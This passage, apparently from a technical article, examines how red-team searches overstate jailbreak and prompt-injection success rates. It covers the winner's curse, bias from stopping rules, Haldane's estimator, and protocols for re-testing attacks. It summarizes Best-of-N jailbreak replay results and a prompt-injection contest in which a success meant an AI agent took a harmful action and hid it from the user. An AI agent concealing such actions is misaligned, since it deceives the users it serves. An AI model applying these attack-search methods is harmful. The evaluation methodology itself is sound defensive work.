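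These rules bias the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a team sends a prompt once, drops it if it fails, and sends it one more time if it succeeds. A prompt with a true rate of 10% fails the first time in 90% of cases and ends with a score of 0%. It succeeds and then fails 9% of the time, for a score of 50%, and it succeeds twice 1% of the time, for a score of 100%. The average score is 0.09 × 50% + 0.01 × 100% = 5.5%, a little over half the true rate. The average is too low because the team sends the prompt again after an early success, when another attempt can lower the score, but not after an early failure, when another attempt could raise it. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this downward bias arises under fairly general conditions.

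Nie and colleagues' result covers a candidate picked in advance and scored at a time fixed in advance, so it would be a mistake to treat the scores from a bandit search as conservative. If a team applies the same two-draw rule to 200 prompts that all work 10% of the time, the scores still average 5.5%. But there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) that at least one prompt succeeds twice, and the team will then report an attack with a success rate of 100%.

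Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, sort out these opposing effects. They separate three decisions that may depend on the results so far:

1. Sampling, or which candidate gets the next draw. The rule is "optimistic" if better results bring a candidate more draws.
2. Stopping, or when the experiment ends. The rule is optimistic if better results end it sooner.
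3. Choosing, or which candidate the team reports. The rule is optimistic if better results make a candidate more likely to be reported.

They prove that if only the sampling is optimistic, a candidate's score is too low on average, or at best correct. If only the stopping or only the choosing is optimistic, the score of the reported candidate is correct or too high. For a candidate picked in advance, they also give the exact size of the bias:

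bias = −(covariance of the score and the number of draws) / (average number of draws).

If high scores tend to go with many draws, as when promising candidates get more draws, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. If high scores tend to go with few draws, as when a success ends the test, the bias is positive.

A typical automated search is optimistic in all three ways, and there is no general rule for which effect is stronger. Shin and colleagues worked out the net effect for lil'UCB, a well-known bandit algorithm that looks for the best of several options and stops when it has drawn one of them much more often than the rest combined. The score of the option it reports is always too high on average. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the best option was further ahead, because the algorithm then stopped after fewer draws. They left open whether the same holds for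 other algorithms of this kind. A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), gives conditions under which scores still converge on the true rates as draws accumulate, even if all three decisions depend on the data. Red-team searches typically draw each prompt only a few times, which is far from that limit.

### Stopping at the first success

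Many attacks stop once they succeed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) includes this rule in its definition of an iterative attack, which ends for each request when the judge reports a success or the query budget runs out. The rule doesn't distort ASR@N, which measures only whether a success came within N attempts. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same run to estimate how often the successful prompt works.

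Suppose a team sends one unchanged prompt over and over, gets its first success on try T, and estimates the success rate as 1/T. This looks like an ordinary success rate, one success in T tries. But the first success falls on try t with probability p(1 − p)^(t − 1), so the average of the estimate is

p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = −p ln(p) / (1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Shin and colleagues use this case as their simplest example of bias from stopping. For a prompt that works 2% of the time, the formula gives 0.02 × 3.91 / 0.98, or about 8%, four times the true rate. The prompt succeeds on the very first try 2% of the time, and the estimate is then 100%. Those runs alone contribute 2 percentage points to the average, as much as the whole true rate.

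The relative error is larger when successes are rarer. The score is too high by a factor of about 1.4 when p is 50%, 2.6 when p is 10%, and nearly 7 when p is 0.1%.

A cap on the number of tries inflates the score further if the team reports only the runs that succeeded. If a prompt works 2% of the time and each run is limited to 20 tries, about a third of the runs succeed. Among those runs, the average of 1/T, where T is the number of tries up to the first success, is about 20%, ten times the true rate.

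A team with many such runs can remedy this by dividing the total number of successes by the total number of tries, including those in failed runs, instead of averaging the separate values of 1/T. One hundred runs of the 2% prompt without a cap would take about 5,000 tries for 100 successes, which gives an estimate close to 2%. The average number of successes in a run equals p times the average number of tries under any stopping rule that doesn't depend on future results, as long as the average number of tries is finite.

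All of this assumes that the team resends the same prompt. If each try uses a new candidate, the one that finally works has succeeded on its only try, so its search score is 100% however long the search took. If the candidates came from the Beta(1,9) pool, the successful candidate's true rate would average 2/11, or about 18%.

### Haldane's estimator

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane solved the stopping problem for counting blood cells in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). He pointed out that a fixed sample size doesn't suit both common and rare cell types. In a count of 1,000 cells, the standard error for a type that makes up 20% of them is 1.3 points, a precision many purposes don't require. For a type that makes up 1%, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the result is hard to distinguish from 2%. Someone who doesn't know the rate beforehand therefore can't choose a sensible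 sample size.

The alternative is to fix the number of successes, r, and keep going until they have all occurred. If the last one comes on try T, the obvious estimate r/T is too high on average, for the same reason as 1/T. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

(r − 1) / (T − 1)

is unbiased. The final try is a success by design, so it is no evidence of how often successes occur. Leaving it out gives r − 1 successes in T − 1 tries.

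The proof is short for r = 2. The second success falls on try t if that try succeeds and exactly one of the t − 1 tries before it did, which has probability (t − 1) p² (1 − p)^(t − 2). Multiplying by the estimate, 1/(t − 1), leaves p² (1 − p)^(t − 2). Summing over all t ≥ 2 gives p²/p = p.

If a team stops at its third success and that success comes on try 90, Haldane's estimate is 2/89, or 2.2%, while the naive estimate is 3/90, or 3.3%. The numerator is one less than the number of successes, so it is zero for a run that stops at the first success. The team then has to keep sending the prompt until at least the second success before it can use this method.

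An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With r = 2, success on the first two tries gives an estimate of 100%. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites a guarantee that, for r of 3 or more, the mean squared error divided by p² stays below 1/(r − 2) whatever the true rate p. The square root of this bound puts the typical error below half the true rate with r = 6 and below a fifth with r = 27. For a prompt that works 2% of the time, reaching 6 successes takes an average of 300 tries, and reaching 27 takes 1,350. The team can get this relative precision without knowing the rate in advance, but a low rate will require many tries, and the guarantee no longer applies if the team gives up before the r-th success.

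Haldane's estimator removes only the bias from stopping. If a team calculates it for 200 prompts and reports only the highest estimate, that estimate is still biased upward by the winner's curse, and the bias can be large when r is small.

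## How large the inflation has been in experiments

The gap between the best candidate's success rate and the average doesn't show how much of the best score is luck. Maple and colleagues measure this gap as the best success rate minus the mean, divided by the best. For their attack on Mistral-7B, the best rate is 81% and the mean is 16%, which gives 0.80, and most of that gap is probably real. For the 200 equal candidates, the best score averages 58% and the true rate is 10%, which gives 0.83, but all of that gap is luck. Separating luck from real differences requires sending the successful prompts again, unchanged, and comparing the new success rate with the old one. Few studies have done this for attacks, and the most direct one is two years old.

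### Sending successful prompts again

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each target model random variations of 159 harmful requests. They made up to 10,000 attempts per request, normally stopping at the first harmful reply. A winning prompt had therefore usually been tried only once, which gave it a search score of 100%.

They then sent the winning prompts another 100 times each. At temperature 1, the text prompts produced harmful replies 30% of the time on average, the image prompts 25% and the audio prompts 15%. The search scores were therefore 70 to 85 percentage points too high.

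These averages come from the paper's results section, and other parts of the paper differ. The introduction puts the overall figure at about 20%. A table caption puts the text average at 32% for temperature 1 and 47% for temperature zero, but the six models in the table average only 29% and 33%. The figures for individual models are more useful:

| Target model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
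|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

At temperature zero, the winning prompts tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever. The 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore means that about half of the prompts worked, not that each prompt worked half the time. The split probably arose because the main search ran at temperature 1, where a prompt can succeed through an unusual reply. At temperature zero, a prompt nearly always gets its most typical reply, which was evidently harmless for many of the winning prompts.

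The winning variations were lucky, but they were also better than most of the variations the search had passed over. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 34% of requests within 50 attempts and 78% within 10,000, so more than half of the successes took over 50 attempts. If all variations of a request were equally good, the winners for those requests would work again at most about 2% of the time. Even if every other winner worked every time, the overall average would then be about 44%. The actual average was 46%, so some variations must have been much stronger than others.

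Judging errors can make winning attacks look less reliable than they are, because a false positive counts as a success once and then usually fails to repeat. Hughes and colleagues limited this problem by reading every output their judge model flagged during the search.

### Replays from a public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a prompt injection contest with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user.

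The organizers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on every model. Many failed on the same model they had originally broken. At least 50% of the attacks that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked on them again, about the same share as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models that had been much easier to break.

Part of the selection took place before any judging, because participants saw the model's reply before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The organizers also removed duplicates of the same attack on the same model and scenario, so the published counts don't show how many times someone repeated an attack before it worked.

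Still, a repeat rate of 50% is remarkable for Claude Opus 4.5, on which only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a search sends each candidate once and keeps those that succeed. It keeps a candidate with true rate p with probability p, so strong candidates are overrepresented among the winners. The average true rate of the winners is

(average of p²) / (average of p) = (average of p) + (variance of p) / (average of p).

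If all candidates are equally likely to succeed, the variance is zero and the winners succeed on replay no more often than any other candidate would. But if one attack in 100 works half the time and the other 99 never work, 0.5% of attempts succeed and the winners succeed on replay 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 seems closer to the second case, although only 44 of the replayed attacks had originally broken it.

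This is evidence against the expectation that inflation is worst on models that are hard to break. That expectation assumed that such models resist nearly all attacks about equally well, but in the competition a few attacks worked fairly reliably on the robust models while almost all others failed. The older results are mixed. Hughes and colleagues re-tested text prompts on six models. The two Gemini models had been the hardest to break, and the prompts that had broken them were the least reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the next hardest, but the prompts that had broken it were the most reliable.

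The replays also provide a better baseline for judging whether attacks transfer from one model to another. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Sending them to Claude Opus 4.5 again would also have lowered their original score of 100%, by up to half, so on some models the change of model may not have reduced their success at all.

### How much attacks differ

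Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of true success rates more directly in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks, sent each one 50 times to an application that also ran on GPT-4o, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Most of the attacks worked rarely or never, and a smaller number worked fairly often. This supports the Beta(1,9) example's assumption that a search usually finds many weak attacks and a few decent ones, but the experiment covered only one target and one way of writing attacks.

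Two attack generators can have the same single-attempt ASR even if one produces many attacks that work occasionally and the other produces a few that work nearly always. Freenor and colleagues prefer the second generator, because someone who can try each attack several times can find its successes more consistently.

Fifty draws per attack reduce the winner's curse but don't remove it. If all 384 attacks had a true success rate of 10%, the highest-scoring one would still succeed on about 24% of its 50 draws, on average.

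Freenor and colleagues also produced ten possible additions to the generator's instructions and kept the one with the highest average success rate. If they tested each version on 384 new attacks, the standard error of its average was at most about 2.5 points, however many times they repeated each attack. The best of ten equally good versions would then look, on average, at most about 4 points better than it was. They chose the best of ten for both optimization methods they compared, so the bias probably has little effect on that comparison. But it slightly exaggerates the improvement over the original generator, which they had not selected this way.

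### When candidates resemble one another

Developers who choose prompts for ordinary tasks have the same problem, and the inflation is easier to measure there. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (preprint, August 2026) uses four "correctness matrices", which are tables recording whether the model answered each test item correctly with each prompt. With a complete table, a researcher can simulate thousands of searches without running the model again, by drawing some prompts and items at random and picking the prompt with the best score.

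Two small open models classified the sentiment of film reviews, told subjective sentences from objective ones, and sorted news stories by topic. The simulated searches compared 1 to 100 prompts on 20 to 200 items. The inflation grew with the number of prompts and fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the items cut it by about half. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points on the subjectivity task.

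One hundred prompts give a search fewer than 100 separate chances of a lucky score if they tend to succeed and fail on the same items. In the extreme case all 100 answer every item identically, so they all get the same score and picking the highest adds no inflation. The *effective number of candidates* is the number of independent candidates that would behave like the real pool. The preprint estimates it in two ways. One method works backward from the observed inflation. The other, called a participation ratio, uses the eigenvalues λ of the candidates' correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. In its usual form the ratio is

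effective number = (sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

The ratio is K when the K candidates are uncorrelated, because all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when they are perfectly correlated, because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. For 100 candidates in which every pair has a correlation of 0.7, the ratio is about 2.

By both methods, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model overlapped the most, with an effective number of 2% to 4% of the actual number. The effective number was 14% to 24% of the actual number for prompts written by hand and for paraphrases and mutations of existing prompts. The preprint's working hypothesis had predicted the opposite.

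The exact effective number is hard to reconcile with the largest inflation, 8.8 points. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of three or four equally good, independent candidates would be overrated by about 5 points at most. It would take about 16 such candidates to produce 8.8 points. The effective number therefore seems a better guide to how much prompts overlap than to the exact size of the inflation.

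The effective number of candidates did prove useful for correcting scores, however. The preprint compares six ways of reporting the winner's score. One leaves it uncorrected, and three others use a simple split of the test items, cross-fitting (which splits them repeatedly) or a bootstrap estimate. The last two subtract the boost that the best of many candidates is expected to get from luck, calculated from either the actual or the effective number of candidates. No other method had a lower mean squared error than subtraction with the effective number.

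Subtracting a correction based on the actual number of candidates overshot so badly that leaving the score alone was better. A common formula subtracts √(2 ln K) standard errors for K candidates. For 105 candidates, that is about 3 standard errors, or up to 15 points on 100 items. For three candidates, it is about 1.5 standard errors, or up to 7 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses repeated splitting as the basis of its reporting protocol, SIREN.

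### What carries over to attacks

A red team can't simply use a small effective number in its own correction, because luck in red teaming has two sources. One is the choice of goals. If a team tests 40 similar prompt templates on the same 50 goals, an easy set of goals raises all their scores together, so picking the best template gains little from this luck.

But each template also gets its own random replies from the target model, so even two prompts that differ by a single comma can score differently by luck. The 200 equal candidates all have the same true strength, and the winner's score is still 48 points too high. If a team treated 200 near-copies, each tested five times on a single goal, as three effective candidates, it would correct far too little. The effective number is more relevant when a team scores every candidate on many shared goals and samples enough replies to average out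 the luck.

The method of simulating searches from stored results should carry over better. The preprint checked it against real runs of EvoPromptGA, an evolutionary prompt search, and the measured inflation fell within the simulations' predicted 90% range on all three tasks. A red team could build a similar table from its logs, but it would need many draws for each prompt and goal, because a single stored verdict is already affected by the luck the team is trying to measure.

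In the simulations, the best way to use a fixed number of tests also depended on how much room there was for improvement. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best approach was to try few prompts and use nearly all the tests to measure them well. On a task with more room for improvement, trying more prompts kept improving results, although the prompts overlapped heavily. By analogy, a red team that still expects to find a much stronger attack has more reason to search widely than one whose candidates all perform about the same.

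### Archives of lucky solutions

Some searches keep many winners. MAP-Elites, the most widely used method of this kind, sorts solutions into a grid by how they behave and keeps the highest scorer in each cell. Samvelyan and colleagues applied the same general approach to attack prompts in 2024. A red team's grid might, for example, have one cell for each combination of attack style and type of harm. The winner in any cell can be there because of a lucky score.

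Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the damage on four simulated robot tasks with random noise. After each search they tested every solution in the archive another 512 times and rebuilt the grid from the median results. They then calculated how much of the archive's total score had disappeared:

loss = (original total − corrected total) / original total.

Ordinary MAP-Elites, which tests each solution only once, had the largest loss of any method. On three of the four tasks, even a version that generated every solution at random lost significantly less. Flageat and Cully attribute this to MAP-Elites building on its existing winners, so that it tests many similar solutions until one scores well by luck. On one task, a simulated walking robot, the random version had the better archive after they re-scored both. The loss reflects both overrated performance and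 solutions that turned out to belong in a different cell.

*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) points out that lucky solutions can also keep better ones out of their cells, just as an overrated incumbent does in a search that keeps only one winner. One remedy is to test every solution several times before admitting it. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), ten tests per solution significantly reduced the loss on every task. But repeated testing leaves fewer tests for finding new solutions. When Flageat and Cully allowed only 256 tests per round, it produced worse archives than ordinary MAP-Elites. They suspect that it rejected unreliable early solutions that could have led to better ones.

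Flageat, Huber and colleagues instead admit solutions to the archive after one test and spend a quarter of each round's tests re-scoring those already there. With 128 tests per round, 96 go to new solutions and 32 to old ones. On standard benchmarks, this matched or beat the best existing method. In Li's simulation of a single incumbent, by contrast, the search did better when it kept its old scores. Neither study used attacks, so it is unclear which one an attack search resembles more.

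### Iterative attacks on current models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare search scores with re-test rates for iterative attacks on models released in 2026. Some recent work comes close. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a prompt as successful only if the judge labels all of k responses harmful. This removes most prompts that worked once by luck, but it doesn't estimate how often the remaining ones work. With k = 5, it would also reject about two-thirds of prompts that succeed on 80% of their draws.

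*JailWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on robot controllers, re-tested prompts that had worked from at least one simulated starting position. The share that still succeeded fell as the number of starting positions rose to 20. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, rank the weaknesses found by their evolutionary search partly by reproducibility. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) freezes the attack ideas from its search and then allows one attack on each new task, which tests whether the ideas generalize rather than whether a particular prompt works again.

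The results for random variations can't tell us how large the inflation is for attacks that refine a prompt over many rounds, because refinement could raise or lower it. Refined prompts may work more reliably when repeated than those of Hughes and colleagues, which would lower the inflation, but each extra round is also another chance to record a lucky score, which would raise it.

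## Re-testing the kept attacks on fresh outputs

A *re-test* measures a frozen candidate again, on draws that weren't used to choose it. The measured success rate is correct on average, no matter how many candidates the team tried or how the search worked. Subtracting the bias with a formula requires assumptions about both the number of candidates and the search method.

### The procedure

The steps have to happen in this order:

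1. Freeze the shortlist and the judge. The team records the exact text of each prompt, the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the rule that decides what counts as a success. If somebody improves a prompt later, the improved version is a new candidate.
2. Fix the number of draws and the analysis. A team that adds draws when a result looks disappointing, or chooses afterward between two ways of counting successes, is selecting again.
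3. Sample new outputs. Replies that the search has already scored don't count, and the team must turn off any cache that would return them.
4. Report every candidate on the shortlist, including those that never worked again.
5. Discard the search scores. They belong in the log but not in the estimate. If a winner with 4 successes out of 5 gets five fresh draws and succeeds on two, pooling the results gives 60%, and half of that evidence still carries the luck of selection. Special methods can combine the two sets of draws without bias, but simple pooling can't.

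### What else may need to be new

By itself, re-testing an attack on fresh outputs supports a claim only about the prompt, goal, judge and model version tested.

| What the team renews | What it can then claim |
|---|---|
| Draws | This prompt works x% of the time for this goal on this model version, by this judge's standard |
| Draws and judge | The same, with less risk that the prompt won by exploiting one judge's mistakes |
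| Draws and goals | This prompt template works on x% of harmful requests of this kind |
| Draws and model version | This prompt works x% of the time on the new version |
| The whole search, on new goals | This attack procedure reaches x% of such goals within N attempts |

Re-testing removes random error from the measured success rate, but not systematic error by the judge. Suppose a judge model always mistakes a certain kind of harmless reply for a harmful one. The search will favor prompts that draw out such replies, and those prompts will score just as well on fresh outputs if the same judge labels them.

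The last row addresses a different question from the others. Xu and colleagues, whose SIREN protocol deals with prompts for ordinary tasks, distinguish between two questions: which candidate looked best in one search, and what to expect from running the same search again and using whatever it returns. Re-testing one winner does little to answer the second question, because another search would have found a different winner.

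### How genetics came to require replication

Geneticists had this problem on a large scale and made re-testing a condition of publication. A genome-wide association study looks for inherited differences that make a disease more likely. Human DNA varies from person to person at millions of single positions, called variants. Researchers read several hundred thousand of these in people with and without the disease, and test whether one version of each is more common among the patients. They usually express the effect as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1.2 means each copy of the riskier version raises the odds of disease by 20%, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

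If geneticists tested a million variants at the usual 5% significance level, about 50,000 would pass by chance. They therefore use a much stricter threshold, commonly 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. This keeps out most false discoveries, but it makes the winner's curse worse for the real ones, because a weak variant passes only if chance has exaggerated its effect in that sample. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* separates this bias from the bias caused by ranking variants and looking at the top of the list. Red teams introduce the first bias when they keep every attack that scores above some cutoff, and the second when they keep the best.

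*Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies* (Xu, Craiu and Sun, 2011) describes a typical two-stage study of the skin disease psoriasis. The researchers first tested 438,670 variants in a discovery sample of 1,359 patients and 1,400 other people. They then tested the 21 most promising variants in an independent sample of about 10,000 people. *The projack* compares the two sets of results for ten variants from this study. All ten odds ratios were closer to 1 in the second sample, although the strongest effect shrank comparatively little.

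According to *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis, 2009), most links between genes and traits reported before genome-wide studies began failed to replicate. Researchers had used small samples and ordinary significance thresholds, even though any given variant was very unlikely to matter. They had also been lax about what counted as replication. After one team reported a variant, another would test several nearby variants and call the finding replicated if any of them passed.

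Replication rules in genetics call for the same variant (or a near-perfect stand-in), the same statistical model and the same direction of effect. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* recounts that a working group of two US research institutes published recommendations in 2007, and that many leading journals stopped accepting associations without concrete evidence of replication. Red teams can be lax about replication too. If a prompt fails its re-test, and somebody rewords it until it works and records it as confirmed, the team has run another small search rather than a replication.

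Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, collected 100 papers that had tried to replicate a total of 1,652 findings. If the original effects had been accurate, 91% of the findings should have passed a 5% significance test in the second sample. Only 48% did. They then shrank each original effect according to how close it had come to the original study's significance threshold, and the predicted rate fell to 54%.

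They traced the remaining gap to two problems. Many papers gave one overall sample size when some variants had data from fewer people, and some had looked for replication in people of different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications, and 457 occurred. Winner's curse can therefore explain a replication record that looks like evidence of bad science. By the same reasoning, red teams need to report the number of valid draws for each prompt, and a failed re-test on a different model version is hard to interpret.

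Strong findings are inflated much less. In *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates*, researchers split a large British health database into thirds 100 times and used one third as the discovery sample each time. When a genetic variant passed the significance threshold, its apparent effect on body mass index was up to five times its average over all 100 splits. For variants whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or lower, the inflation was under 25%.

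### Planning for a weaker effect

An inflated first result can also make the re-test too small. Researchers size a replication by the effect they expect to find, and Kraft and colleagues warn that an exaggerated effect leads them to recruit too few people. Xu, Craiu and Sun simulated this for a variant with an odds ratio of 1.2, which the discovery study had less than a 1% chance of detecting. Sample-size calculations based on the discovery estimates gave about 222 participants, but an 80% chance of confirming the effect required 1,170.

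A re-test planned around a winner's inflated score can use too few draws to confirm a real attack. Suppose a prompt scored 4 out of 5, and a red team wants to know whether it works more than 10% of the time. If its true rate were 80%, three fresh draws with a pass mark of two successes would be enough, because the prompt would pass 90% of the time and a prompt with a 10% rate would pass only 3% of the time. But the average true rate of such winners in the Beta(1,9) example is one third. A prompt with that rate would pass only 26% of the time, so the team would usually dismiss a real attack as a fluke. With 20 draws and a pass mark of five successes, the same prompt would pass 85% of the time, and a prompt with a 10% rate would pass only 4% of the time.

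### The second winner's curse

Replication corrects the estimates only if researchers report all the results. Xu, Craiu and Sun applied several corrections to the estimated effects of genetic variants linked to type 1 diabetes. For three of the four variants, the follow-up estimates were larger than most of the corrected ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the winner's curse also inflated the follow-up estimates, though less severely, because the follow-up study had reported effects only for the variants that replicated.

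The same thing happens if a red team re-tests its shortlist and publishes only the attacks that pass. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 30%, and the team sends each one 20 more times and publishes those that succeed at least eight times. About five will pass, and their average success rate in the re-test will be 44%. Readers would see attacks that the team had found in one batch and confirmed in another, with a success rate almost one and a half times the true one.

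A larger re-test reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the team instead gives each of the 20 prompts 100 fresh draws and then names the best one in its headline. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 39%, still 9 points too high, because picking the best prompt turns the re-test into another search. To get a number for the best prompt alone, the team has to test it on a third batch of draws. Otherwise it can report all 20 results unranked.

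### Where red teaming differs from genetics

Fresh data are far easier to collect in red teaming than in genetics. Kraft and colleagues note that a large independent sample can cost too much, and that for some rare diseases the first study may already use nearly all the available DNA. A red team can usually get 100 more replies to a prompt in minutes, so it has much less excuse for skipping the re-test and less need for the statistical corrections that geneticists use when they can't collect a second sample. The exceptions are long agent tasks, where a single attempt can be slow and expensive, and services that limit requests or suspend accounts.

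Correcting for the number of tests is harder in red teaming than in genetics. A genetic study tests a fixed list of variants, so the researchers know how many tests they ran. An attack search generates new candidates in response to earlier results, so nobody can say how many independent tests it amounts to. Red teams therefore have no counterpart to the genetic significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a high search score can't be evidence on its own as a very small p-value can. The re-test is still valid because it doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

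A developer may also update the model or its filters between the search and the re-test, and part of a fall in the success rate from 80% to 33% may then be due to the update. The team can reduce this problem by re-testing soon after the search and by fixing the model version where the service allows it. It can also include a few control prompts whose success rates it has already measured on many draws. If the controls work as often as before, an update is a less likely explanation for the fall.

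In genetics, other investigators usually repeat a study on different people with somewhat different methods, so they don't share all of the original team's mistakes. Kraft and colleagues point out that even this kind of replication can't expose a bias common to many of the studies. When a red team re-runs its own prompts through its own software and judge, nearly everything is the same as in the first measurement, so the re-test can repeat the same biases.

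### How many fresh draws

Suppose the winner that scored 4 out of 5 gets 100 fresh draws and succeeds on 33. A standard 95% interval for a success rate is the Wilson interval. With x successes in n draws, r = x/n and z = 1.96, it is

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 33 successes out of 100, this gives an interval of about 25% to 43% for the prompt's success rate. The interval is still wide, but the old score of 80% is far outside it.

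To plan the number of draws, a simpler formula is accurate enough unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. For a margin of error m at an expected rate p,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

A margin of 5 points at a 30% rate requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 320 draws. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires four times as many, about 1,300. The team should put its guess at the true rate into the formula, not the search score. If it doesn't want to guess, it can use p = 50%, which gives the largest answer, 384 draws for a 5-point margin.

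If a prompt never succeeds in the re-test, the team can still put an upper limit on its true success rate p. The chance of no success in 100 draws is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is just under 3%, so the true rate could still be about 3%. For n draws, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so the team needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 1%. A team that expects a very low rate may do better to keep drawing until it reaches a set number of successes and then use Haldane's estimator.

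All these calculations assume independent draws at the sampling settings the claim is about. Repeats at temperature zero provide much less information because most replies will be nearly the same.

### Stopping a re-test early

A team may want to end a re-test once a prompt clearly works or clearly doesn't, but ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable when used this way. A 95% interval misses the true rate 5% of the time if the team calculates it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the team calculates it at five evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of the five intervals misses is about 14%. A team that stops as soon as it likes the result will often stop at an interval that misses the true rate.

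A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that all contain the true rate with a probability of at least 95%. The team can then stop at any time and for any reason. One simple version keeps every rate p for which

P(exactly x successes in n draws, if the rate is p) > 1 / (20 × (n + 1)).

The term 1/(n + 1) is the probability of x successes if all true rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. The rule therefore drops a rate only when the data are at least 20 times as probable under that assumption as under that rate. For the true rate, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and never borrows. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the rule has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping the true rate.

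With 33 successes in 100 draws, this sequence gives an interval of 19% to 49%, compared with 25% to 43% for the fixed-size test. The interval is wider because it remains valid whenever the team chooses to stop. A team that only needs to know whether a prompt works more than 10% of the time could finish much sooner, since seven successes in the first 20 draws already exclude 10%. It should then report the interval along with the observed success rate of 35%, because stopping on a good result still biases that rate upward.

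### When goals are scarce

Replies are easy to generate, but good test goals take work to write and check. A team with ten prompt templates and 150 goals may need to use the same goals to choose a template and to evaluate the choice. It could choose on one half of the goals and report the result on the other, but the result would then depend on how the goals were split.

SIREN repeats the split and averages the results. After the search, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of K candidates and takes a pool of test items that the search has not used. For each split, the evaluator:

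1. divides the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half;
2. calculates each candidate's success rate s on the scoring half and turns the rates into weights with the softmax function, weight of candidate k = exp(s_k/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)], where a smaller τ puts more weight on the leaders;
3. calculates each candidate's success rate on the held-out half and takes the weighted average of these rates.

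The final estimate is the average over ten splits. SIREN computes the interval with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of items. It calculates how much each item contributed to the estimate through both the held-out scores and the weights, then multiplies the contributions by random numbers 2,000 times to measure how much the total varies.

Softmax weights replace picking the single best candidate because the pick can flip between two nearly equal candidates, and the bootstrap doesn't capture the variation this adds. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, 95% intervals based on a single pick contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights, they contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time.

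The main experiment used math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam for language models. Two automated methods searched for good prompts for eleven open models, with four budgets each. The table gives the average difference between each reported score and a reference value, in percentage points.

| Subject and search method | Winner's score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
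| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture of candidates. The experiment used τ = 1, which gives a candidate with 40% accuracy only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, and the winner's score exceeds it mostly because the winner really is better than average. When Xu and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own choice, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. There was little winner's curse to correct because the shortlists held at most ten prompts and each prompt had been tested on more than 1,000 questions.

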